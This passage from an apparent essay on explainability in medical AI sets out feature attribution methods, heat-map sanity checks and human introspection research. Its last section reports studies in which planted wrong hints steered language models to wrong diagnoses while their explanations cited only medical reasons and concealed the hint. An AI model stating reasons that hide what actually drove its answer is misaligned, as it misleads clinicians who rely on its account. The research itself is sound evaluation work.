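Hatherley and colleagues also compare programmes with doctors. They argue that human experts' explanations often do not match how they reached their judgements, yet people rely on these explanations, so it is unclear why a programme should have to do better.

The best-known evidence on how people explain themselves comes from the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In a series of small experiments, they varied one feature of a situation, measured whether it affected people's responses, and asked the people what had influenced them. The method is much like an ablation test. Four of the experiments went as follows:

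- **Stockings.** 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned its position, and nearly everyone who was asked about it denied that it had mattered.
- **Detergent.** 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered simple questions. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, was meant to make them think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such hints, the expected answers became twice as common, rising from 10% to 20%. The students gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide."
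- **A teacher.** Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was friendly in one version and cold in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent and appearance irritating, and claimed that this had made them like him less. In fact, his coldness had made them dislike his accent and appearance.
- **A novel.** 152 students read an upsetting scene from a novel, some of them without a passage about a baby's dirty crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional effect, but 86% of those who had read it in the scene said that it had increased the effect.

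Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often infer the causes of their own judgements from general ideas about what usually causes such judgements, rather than observing the causes directly. Students who had not read the crib passage predicted almost exactly the effect that those who had read it mistakenly reported. On this account, people give plausible explanations, which are also faithful when the real cause happens to be plausible.

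The experiments have weaknesses, most of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. The researchers looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Others may have been right that something else mattered more. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that many readers of the stocking experiment confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the fabrics, yet not know why she preferred the pair on the right. Introspection may therefore still tell people about the process of deciding, but this helps less with the comparison to programmes, because a clinician who asks why a programme gave an output usually wants to know the causes.

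### Evidence about doctors

The study of shoppers choosing stockings is weak evidence about how doctors make diagnoses. Clancey's report that physicians often could not justify rules they followed is more relevant, but it did not come from an experiment.

Researchers can estimate what influences doctors' judgements without asking them for reasons. They write short case descriptions, vary the findings systematically, and fit a regression to the doctors' judgements to give each finding a weight. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a study protocol, notes that such a model predicts the judgements accurately but does not necessarily show what the doctors were thinking. *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* used this method to study how general practitioners in Ireland assessed patients with chronic low back pain.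 The practitioners gave more weight to biomedical signs when judging severity, and more to motivation and self-esteem when judging the risk of future disability.

These weights amount to a feature attribution for a doctor. To learn whether doctors know what influences them, researchers would also have to ask each doctor how much every finding counted and compare her answers with the weights. The claim that doctors explain their diagnoses unfaithfully is therefore reasonable, but it relies heavily on experiments with people who were not making diagnoses.

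### Is there a double standard?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think people expect more transparency from programmes than they get from each other. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that explains her decision, and people don't expect an account of her neurons as well. Zerilli and colleagues would accept explanations at a similar level from a programme. They object to a 2018 report in which a committee of Britain's House of Lords rejected any AI with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation". Human decision-makers do not meet that standard, and the rule could keep accurate programmes out of medicine.

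Three experiments reported by Bonezzi (2022) suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. The researchers' explanation, according to Young's (2022) report for the British Psychological Society, is that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. That explanation makes the double standard look like a mistake, but there could still be good reasons for it.

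Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, divides the argument into two premises. The first is that opaque programmes are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want them to be more transparent. Someone could accept the first premise and still reject the second, because transparency might be more necessary for a programme than for a person, or easier to provide. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend higher standards for algorithms in some situations.

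One relevant difference between a doctor and a programme is that a colleague can question a doctor. If she says she diagnosed strep because of the pus, he can ask whether she would still have done so without it, or why she ignored the cough. Her answers may be partly invented, but the questions may make her look again and change her mind. Clinicians cannot question a fixed paragraph or heat map in this way. They can come closer with a programme that lets them change an input and run the case again, and the result is a fact about the programme rather than a guess.

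A doctor's unspoken influences are also likely to be things other people know about, such as tiredness or a similar case last week. She would not diagnose strep because of a wooden spatula. Nisbett and Wilson found that people explain themselves correctly when the real causes are plausible. A doctor's explanations may therefore be right quite often, because her training has taught her to respond to medically plausible signs. A classifier responds to whatever predicted the label in its training data, so a medically plausible guess about its reasons is less likely to be correct.

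Finally, as Gerdes herself points out, a doctor has to explain decisions and is accountable for mistakes, while an AI is not. A patient can hold a doctor to the reasons the doctor gave, and a doctor who invents reasons may face consequences. Nobody can hold a programme to account in this way, so its maker or the hospital has to vouch for its explanation, which requires some evidence that the explanation is faithful.

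A programme is also easier to test than a doctor. An engineer can run the same patient's case through it a thousand times, changing one finding each time, whereas a doctor would remember the case. A fault in one programme can also affect every hospital that uses it. So it seems fair to require more testing of programmes than of doctors, though not an account of every step in their calculations.

### Using explanations to find shortcuts

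Engineers and researchers who audit a programme can often use less faithful explanations than clinicians need, because they treat an explanation as a lead and then test it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, audited the kind of classifier that other researchers had reported as highly accurate at detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The positive and negative images in the training data came from different sources, so any difference between the sources could help a classifier tell positive images from negative ones.

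DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps and also used a generative model, which produces new images, to make negative X-rays look positive to the classifier and vice versa, then examined what had changed. Both methods highlighted features outside the lungs, such as the markers that label the patient's left or right side. The classifiers did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues add that an external test can miss a shortcut because the same shortcut may also work at the new hospital, a problem that a defender of validation would need to address.

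In a later audit, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) examined five classifiers for skin lesions. They used a generative model to alter photographs so that a classifier would rate the lesion as more or less likely to be cancer, and dermatologists described the differences between the versions. The classifiers relied partly on signs that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. The generative model only produced the images, so dermatologists had to identify which changes were medically relevant.

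Auditors can tolerate more errors in explanations than clinicians can, because they look at many cases. Suppose heat maps for the throat-photograph programme highlight the spatula in only 30% of the photographs in which the spatula determined the output. A clinician looking at one such photograph has a 30% chance of seeing the problem. An auditor looking at 20 has a 99.9% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.7²⁰), if the misses are independent. She can then paint over the spatula to check whether it affects the output.

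But the misses may not be independent. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artificial shortcuts in training images, so they knew what their models relied on. They then tested whether three types of post-hoc explanation would reveal a shortcut to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods were ineffective, especially for shortcuts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Looking at 20 heat maps, or even 200, won't help if none of them can show blur in a recognisable way. Feature attributions also sometimes pointed to a shortcut that the model did not use.

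These results are compatible with the successful audits. DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to suspect the COVID-19 classifiers because the images came from separate sources. A marker on an X-ray is also easy to recognise once a map highlights it. Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations cannot reliably detect shortcuts. An audit is therefore useful if it finds a shortcut, but gives only weak reassurance if it finds none.

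### Five purposes

*Data over dialogue* (2025) complains that the aims of post-hoc methods are often under-specified, particularly because different people need different explanations. The debate about approximate explanations involves at least five aims, and each makes its own demands:

- **Checking one output.** The clinician has a single explanation for a single patient. It has to identify what mattered most to this output, and a method that is faithful on average may still fail her.
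- **Settling a disagreement.** She needs to know which finding she and the programme treat differently, and whether the output would change if she corrected it.
- **Finding shortcuts.** An auditor can use explanations that are often wrong, provided that they give her something to test and do not always miss the same kind of shortcut.
- **Informing the patient.** A sound medical argument may answer the patient's question about her illness even if the programme never used it. The clinician should not then present it as the programme's reasoning.
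- **Keeping a record for accountability.** After a serious mistake, investigators need the original inputs and the exact version of the programme so that they can run the case again. A saved explanation shows what the clinician saw at the time, but it is evidence of what the programme did only if it was faithful.

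## Whether a ranked list of findings can describe a decision that combines them

To check an output or settle a disagreement with a programme, a clinician needs to know which findings mattered for this patient. Most explanation software gives her a feature attribution, which assigns each finding a number and usually ranks the findings by it. Such a list would be exactly right for the Centor score, which adds up points for each sign. A single number for each finding is harder to interpret when the effect of one finding depends on the others.

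An invented malaria programme is small enough to work through by hand. It uses three findings, each of which counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

risk = 0.05 + 0.55 × fever × travel + 0.30 × low platelets

The formula multiplies fever by recent travel to the tropics, so neither raises the risk without the other. A low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, raises the risk with or without them. The risk is 0.05 for a patient with none of these findings and 0.90 for a patient with all three. The second patient's doctor sees the 0.90 but not the formula, and wants to know how the programme reached that figure.

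### How LIME works

LIME needs no access to the inside of a programme. It works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the patient, each with some of the findings removed at random.
2. Run the programme on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Give the copies that most resemble the real patient more influence on the result.
4. Fit a simple weighted sum to the outputs. The weight of each finding is its attribution.

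The software divides an image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and hides some patches in each copy. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases* applies this to microscope images and colours each patch red or blue according to its weight. LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g). L measures how badly *g* reproduces the programme *f* on the copies, πₓ is how much each copy counts, and Ω penalises complexity in *g*.

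The third step can change the ranking. If all eight combinations of the malaria findings count equally, LIME gives fever a weight of 0.275, travel 0.275 and low platelets 0.30. If the copies with only one finding missing count far more than the rest, the weights approach 0.55, 0.55 and 0.30. Low platelets can therefore rank first or last for the same patient and programme, depending on a setting the doctor never sees.

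### How Shapley values work

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment fairly among players who earned it together. SHAP, a popular family of software, calculates or estimates them for the inputs of a model. The calculation starts from a baseline, here a patient with none of the findings, and adds the real patient's findings one at a time. Each finding gets credit for the change in the output when it arrives. Since the credit depends on the order, the method averages over every possible order:

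| Order of arrival | Fever | Travel | Low platelets |
|---|---|---|---|
| fever, travel, platelets | 0 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| fever, platelets, travel | 0 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| travel, fever, platelets | 0.55 | 0 | 0.30 |
| travel, platelets, fever | 0.55 | 0 | 0.30 |
| platelets, fever, travel | 0 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| platelets, travel, fever | 0.55 | 0 | 0.30 |
| **Average** | **0.275** | **0.275** | **0.30** |

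The general formula for finding *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of findings other than *i*, including the empty group. Here *n* is the total number of findings, |S| is the number in the group, and v(S) is the programme's output when the patient has only the findings in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the findings in which exactly that group comes before *i*, and the second is the change in output when *i* joins the group. The values always add up to the difference between the patient's output and the baseline's, which is 0.85 here.

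Each additional yes/no finding doubles the number of combinations, so three findings have eight and 20 have 1,048,576. The software therefore usually works from a sample of combinations or uses a shortcut specific to the type of model. *Interpretable CRAM‑Enhanced Lightweight Dual‑Branch CNN for Real‑Time Breast Cancer Histopathology* describes the version for images, which divides each picture into about 50 patches, enough for roughly a quadrillion combinations, and fills some patches with an average colour.

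### How gradient saliency maps work

The third method needs access to the network. It measures how much the score for a diagnosis would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter. The software runs the image through the network, then works backwards through the layers to calculate this slope, or gradient, for every pixel at once. Pixels with steep slopes get bright colours on the heat map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe the main variants:

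- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting maps.
- Guided backpropagation discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, which makes the map look cleaner.
- Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a set of coarse maps of visual patterns. It weights each map by its average slope, adds them up, keeps the positive part and stretches the result over the image.
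- Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline such as a black image. It averages the slopes along the path from there to the real image, then multiplies each average by the change in that pixel.

If the malaria findings could vary smoothly between 0 and 1, the slopes for this patient would be 0.55 for fever, 0.55 for travel and 0.30 for low platelets. Integrated Gradients would give 0.275, 0.275 and 0.30, because it averages each slope along the path from the baseline to the patient, and the slopes for fever and travel rise steadily from 0 to 0.55 along that path.

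### A correct list that misleads

Suppose the doctor gets the Shapley values and then learns that the entry about travel belongs to another patient. The list puts travel's share at 0.275, so she expects the risk to fall from 0.90 to 0.625 without it. When she deletes the entry, the risk falls by 0.55, to 0.35, because the fever no longer counts either. Removing low platelets, which the list ranks first, would have cut the risk by only 0.30.

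The Shapley calculation is correct. Fever and travel jointly added 0.55 to the risk, and splitting that equally between them is fair. But the equal shares do not predict the effect of removing one finding, because removing either fever or travel lowers the risk by the full 0.55. The removal effects cannot serve as shares either, since they add up to 0.55 + 0.55 + 0.30 = 1.40, although the three findings together raised the risk by only 0.85.

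The shares also depend on the baseline. At a clinic where every patient has a fever, a natural baseline is a patient with a fever but neither of the other findings. Against that baseline, this patient's Shapley values would be 0 for fever, 0.55 for travel and 0.30 for low platelets. Both lists are correct, but a doctor cannot interpret either without knowing which baseline the software used.

A better explanation for this patient lists "fever together with travel, 0.55" and "low platelets, 0.30". Additive models with pairs also avoid the problem by giving a pair of findings its own term. For an opaque model, someone first has to work out which findings the model combines.

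### Findings that can replace each other

Relying on ablation tests instead of the shares can also mislead when either of two findings is enough to raise the estimated risk. Suppose a programme puts the risk at 0.1 if two tests are both negative and at 0.9 if at least one is positive, and a patient has two positive results. If an engineer deletes either result alone, the output stays at 0.9. She could conclude that the programme used neither test, although the output would fall to 0.1 if she deleted both.

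Shapley values do better here. Whichever test arrives first raises the risk by 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.4. The list at least identifies the tests as important. But it does not reveal that either would have been enough, as a comparison of three invented programmes makes clear:

| Rule | Both tests positive | One result deleted | Both deleted | Shapley value of each test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
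| Each positive test adds 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| One positive test is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Both tests must be positive | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A doctor who doubts one of the results needs to know which rule applies, because without that result her patient's risk could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. She cannot tell the rule from the ranked lists, because all three are identical.

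So if removing a finding changes the output, that is good evidence that the programme used it, but removing findings one at a time cannot prove that the programme ignored one. Such tests can also miss shortcuts. If the throat photographs from the emergency department contained both a wooden spatula and a hospital label, and either was enough to produce a high probability, the probability would stay high after painting over the spatula alone. The same problem arises when researchers delete single sentences from a language model's written reasons.

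The remedy is to remove findings in groups. Twenty findings have 190 pairs, which a computer can test quickly, but removing pairs would still miss three tests that can all replace one another. Only testing all 1,048,576 combinations rules out every such case.

Medical images often contain this kind of redundancy. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) compares explanation methods and reports that LIME gave only low weights when tumour filled the whole image. Hiding one patch of tumour changes the model's output little if the rest of the image is also tumour. A pathologist could read the pale heat map as weak evidence of tumour, when the image actually contained more tumour than usual.

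Findings that usually occur together cause a related difficulty when developers retrain a programme. Suppose two blood tests for inflammation nearly always rise together. One version of the programme may rely mostly on the first test, and the next, equally accurate version mostly on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of such findings can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful list would swap the two tests after the update, even for the same patient, while an unchanged list would be wrong about one version. Developers could avoid the conflict by listing the two tests as tied.

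### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit. It concerns a user who looks at a finding's attribution and tries to infer how the output would respond if that finding changed somewhat. The theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that its numbers add up to the difference between the patient's output and the average output for the baseline.
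- The method is linear. If a model only adds separate contributions, each finding gets the number it would get if its contribution were the whole model.
- The finding can vary continuously around the patient's value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that interests the user.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour the user wants to distinguish near the patient with simple straight-line behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

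SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet the first two conditions. When all four hold, no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat guessing. For example, if a user wants to distinguish models whose output rises from models whose output falls, her guaranteed success rates on the two kinds cannot add up to more than 100%, the same total she would get by tossing a coin and being right 50% of the time on each.

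For example, the output of the pneumonia programme with the fever rule was 10% at 37 °C, 28% at 40 °C and 19% at 41 °C. For a patient at 41 °C, temperature has a Shapley value of +9 percentage points when the baseline is the same patient at 37 °C. From this value, a doctor would expect the risk to fall if the patient cooled slightly, but at 40 °C it would rise to 28%. If another programme's output rose steadily from 10% to 19% over the same range, temperature would also have a value of +9 points, but the doctor's expectation would be right. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a pair of models exists for any two behaviours a user might want to tell apart.

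They also warn that a finding with a Shapley value of zero can still affect the output, because its effects can cancel out in the average. A team studying which patients cancer trials should admit had concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the estimated benefit of treatment, but the values alone do not establish this.

The theorem concerns what attributions can guarantee, and it would hold even if misleading models were rare. It therefore does not mean that attributions mislead users half the time in practice. To investigate how often the problem occurs, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for one very simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions revealed either the direction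 of a feature's effect or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

None of those datasets involved diagnosis, and the image tests treated single pixels as features, which are harder to judge than whole regions. The theorem also does not directly cover yes/no findings, because they cannot vary continuously, but the three programmes with two tests show that a similar ambiguity can arise with such findings.

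Several things remain possible:

- If a model only adds its inputs in fixed proportions, the usual methods describe it correctly.
- A plain gradient correctly predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change.
- Anyone who can run the model repeatedly can change the input and observe the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a model responds to a watermark of ten pixels, with no false alarms. They assume a known limit on how fast the output can change.

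The last option is a large-scale ablation test. It is practical for one well-defined question, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that must vary together.

### Why methods disagree

Many developers run several explanation methods on the same output and hope they will agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists from technology and finance companies, 21 of whom said they had often seen methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets, which covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. Again, none of the datasets was medical.

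On the data about defendants, which had only seven features, ten of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in the same position. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. For single pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Disagreement tended to increase with the number of features and the complexity of the model.

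The two invented examples suggest why methods would disagree even if all the software worked perfectly:

| Method | Travel | Low platelets | Either of two positive tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the finding | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0 |
| LIME, with only the closest copies | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0 |
| LIME, with all copies equal | 0.275 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| Shapley values | 0.275 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
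| Integrated Gradients | 0.275 | 0.30 | 0.4 |

For the two gradient methods, the last column assumes a smooth version of the rule. The methods in the first three rows measure what happens close to the real patient. The other three average over a wider range of imaginary patients, down to one with no findings. Krishna and colleagues found a similar split among the gradient methods in the data about defendants, where plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad but not with Integrated Gradients.

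A disagreement therefore doesn't prove that either method is wrong, but users have to know which quantity they need, and few seem to. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to people who work with such methods, 86% of the answers about how to resolve the conflict were arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or admissions that they didn't know. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, warns them not to choose the heat map that matches their impression, because that only confirms what they already believe. It advises them to consult validation data, report the discrepancy to the vendor and rely on their own clinical judgement.

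### Testing heat maps

People find heat maps convincing partly because they can recognise what the maps highlight. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on what a network had learned. They replaced the learned weights in trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. Randomising every layer removes everything the network learned, so a map that explained the original network should change completely.

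Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation, and a combination of it with Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps throughout. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. The numbers changed, with positive and negative contributions scrambled, but a person could still make out the bird's outline. The method multiplies the gradients by the image, so the image remains visible whatever the gradients are.

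In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could only memorise them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in a picture, as if the network had learned what digits look like. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple tool that traces outlines without a trained model. In the same way, a heat map could outline a tumour on a scan even if the network had learned nothing about tumours.

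*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the randomisation test depend on the task. It used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, and both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed the test. So failure on one set of images is not enough reason to reject a method for all images. Passing is also limited evidence, because it shows that a map depends on the network but not that it highlights the right things.

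Researchers have repeated such tests on medical images. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) examined eight methods on two sets of X-rays. One set had precise outlines of the abnormality and the other had boxes around it. The tests covered four properties:

- whether the map highlighted the abnormality;
- whether it changed when the network's learned numbers became random;
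- whether it stayed similar when the same type of network was trained again;
- whether it stayed similar for a different type of network.

Each of the eight methods failed at least one test. Five failed the randomisation test on the first set of X-rays, and two failed it on the second. All eight were also worse at locating abnormalities than networks trained for that purpose, and the study recommends those networks when location is the main concern.

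Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared heat maps for chest X-rays with a human benchmark. According to *Saliency Map and Deep Learning in Binary Classification of Brain Tumours*, all the methods they tested located abnormalities significantly worse than people did. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025) reported an even poorer result for three-dimensional scans. A radiologist who did not know which model had produced each map judged that only 37 of 150 Grad-CAM maps highlighted the slice containing the lesion, and that none pointed to its core.

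These location tests do not measure faithfulness directly. If a network relies on a marker at the edge of an X-ray, a faithful map should highlight the marker instead of the lung, and would score badly. A poor score can therefore mean that the map misrepresents what the network used or that the network used features unrelated to the disease. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* shows the same ambiguity in photographs of the retina. For eyes with glaucoma, the maps mostly highlighted the parts of the optic disc that doctors examine, but only on images from the researchers' own dataset. On images from elsewhere, the networks became less accurate and the agreement disappeared. The networks may have started to use different features, or the maps may have become less reliable.

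A more direct approach compares the map with the network's own output. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* argues that maps are not enough to explain a network without rigorous evaluation. It proposes measures of how closely the strength of the highlighting corresponds to the network's predictions, and applies them to brain MRI scans and chest X-rays.

Many studies still do not test their maps. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review from May 2026, found 14 studies of explanations for breast X-rays. Five judged the explanations only by eye, and none measured their effect on the people reading the images.

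### The 2026 pathology comparison

Da Silva measured both plausibility and faithfulness, which makes his study one of the more thorough recent comparisons. He trained three networks on 220,026 small images of tissue to recognise breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, and applied LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and its refinement Grad-CAM++. For 2,847 images with tumour, he compared the area each method highlighted with the area pathologists had outlined. The score is the overlap divided by the total area covered by either, so 1 means a perfect match.

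He measured faithfulness by replacing the highest-ranked pixels with the image's average colour in 100 steps and recording the average fall in the predicted probability of cancer. Because this test removes pixels together, it accounts for redundant evidence better than removing them one at a time.

| Method | Overlap with pathologists (best network) | Average fall in probability (all three networks) |
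|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LIME, average of three versions | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LIME, square grid | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The method that best matched the pathologists was not the most faithful one, but Grad-CAM++ came first on one measure and second on the other, and Grad-CAM was last on both. When two methods highlighted areas of equal size, they typically shared 52% to 71% of that area, depending on the pair. Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026), which reported the study in August, therefore goes too far in concluding that developers cannot have both faithfulness and agreement with pathologists in one tool, and that the methods "cannot agree on what matters most".

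Da Silva also found that the more accurate networks had maps closer to the pathologists' outlines, and takes this as indirect evidence that the networks did not rely on shortcuts. The evidence is weak because it comes from only three networks, all trained on images from the same two hospitals. The overlap scores also cover only tumour images that the network classified correctly, so they exclude the cases the programme gets wrong, where a clinician most needs a reliable explanation. Da Silva says that a study with pathologists is needed before any claim of clinical usefulness.

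### When a list is adequate

A ranked list works better for health records than for images. As *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* points out, an entry such as "glucose" has a clear meaning on its own, whereas a kidney highlighted on a heat map does not prove that the programme recognised a kidney. The heat map can still suggest where to look, but someone must then alter that part of the image to find out whether and why it mattered.

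A ranked list is adequate for records if the findings on it interact very little. Developers can check this for each patient by removing each finding alone and each pair together, then comparing the pair's joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. For travel and low platelets, the separate effects are 0.55 and 0.30, and removing both lowers the risk by 0.85, so there is no interaction. For fever and travel, the separate effects add up to 1.10, but the joint effect is only 0.55. For the two tests that can replace each other, the separate effects are zero and the joint effect is 0.8. With 20 findings, the check takes 210 extra runs. It can miss interactions among three or more findings, so developers should also remove larger groups that doctors would expect to go together, such as all the signs of inflammation.

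The altered records have to be realistic. Deleting "fever" but leaving a temperature of 39.5 °C makes the record contradict itself, so the programme's output for it means little. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* recommends keeping unrealistic cases out of SHAP calculations, partly because a dishonest developer could exploit them to hide which information a programme really uses.

The screen also has to state the baseline, for instance "compared with a patient who has none of these findings". It should give the risk with each finding removed, so that the doctor doesn't have to guess it from the shares. For the malaria patient, it could read, "Risk 90%. Without travel: 35%. Without fever: 35%. Without low platelets: 60%. Fever and travel count only together." The doctor can confirm any of these facts about the programme by changing the entry and running the case again.

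## Whether a language model's stated reasons are the ones that decided its diagnosis

A language model gives its reasons in sentences, so it can describe an interaction that a ranked list would leave out. For example, "The fever matters because she has just come back from the tropics" would be a good account of how the malaria programme reached its output. But a language model could write that sentence regardless of what led to its own diagnosis.

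### How reasons and diagnosis can come apart

Suppose a language model writes three sentences of reasons and then the diagnosis "strep throat". It can use those reasons to produce the diagnosis, but it can also use the case description directly, so the reasons may have made no difference.

Ordinary training does not prevent a model from stating reasons other than the ones that decided its diagnosis. A model learns to write explanations largely from examples written by people, and those examples contain no information about the model's own calculations.

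Two things can be wrong with stated reasoning. The text may not have influenced the diagnosis, so the model would have reached the same one without writing it. Or the text may name the wrong findings, for instance by citing pus when a line in the referral letter reading "probably strep" decided the diagnosis. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, call the first kind of text "decorative" and the second "unfaithful". Decorative text can still be true. A model might settle on strep because of the pus before it writes anything, then correctly write that pus suggests strep. A clinician checking the diagnosis mainly needs the stated reasons to name the right findings.

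A language model's stated reasoning can omit the factor that decided its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues steered models towards particular answers with irrelevant features of the prompt, such as the position of the correct option in the examples. The models' explanations did not mention these features. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers planted hints in the questions and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned them.

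### Planting a hint

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) applied this test to medicine. They asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which are in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and to give two to four sentences of reasoning for each answer. They then asked again with one extra line, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", where B was wrong. A simple program searched the explanations for phrases such as "the hint suggests", and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

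| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Gave the hinted answer | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Altogether, the models gave the wrong hinted answer 239 times, and in 198 of those cases the explanation did not mention the hint. Instead, it gave medical reasons for an answer that the model had usually not chosen when given the same question without the hint.

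This is better evidence of unfaithfulness than most ablation tests provide, because the experimenters added one line and left everything else the same, so they know what caused the change. Language models can change their answers at random, but random changes would have been spread across all the wrong options rather than concentrated on the one in the hint. They would also have been much smaller. Afolabi and colleagues asked the models the same 100 questions without hints in three experiments, with somewhat different instructions, and no model's accuracy varied by more than three percentage points.

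It may have been reasonable for the models to follow the hint, because their training rewards them for taking users' statements seriously and a user who suggests an answer might well know the correct one. But failing to acknowledge the hint is a problem for clinicians, because hospital records contain many similar hints, such as a colleague's provisional diagnosis. If a model adopts that diagnosis and cites only the patient's symptoms, the clinician will mistake the repeated diagnosis for an independent second opinion.

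Claude gave the wrong hinted answer about as often when it mentioned the hint (41 of 51 replies) as when it did not (39 of 49). These acknowledgements would still help a clinician, who could see why the answer had changed and discount it. When the hint was correct, even Claude never mentioned it. Most of those answers would have been right anyway, but the correct hint changed the answer 34 times across the three models.

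Readers may not notice the difference. In another part of the study, five physicians rated the three models' replies to 30 questions patients had posted online. All three scored slightly above 4 out of 5 for logical consistency, although Claude had been far more open about hints than the other two. The ratings measured the replies' plausibility, and the replies contained no planted hints for the physicians to look for.

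The rates depend on the model and probably on how much of its reasoning the researchers examine. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models and used another language model to judge whether their chains of thought acknowledged the hint. In 10,276 cases where a hint had influenced the answer, 69.7% of the chains acknowledged it, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Length is one likely reason for the contrast with GPT-5 and Gemini, since a full chain of thought has more room to mention the hint than an explanation of two to four sentences. The rate also depends on the scoring method. For OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, it was 81.0% with one method and 71.9% with another.

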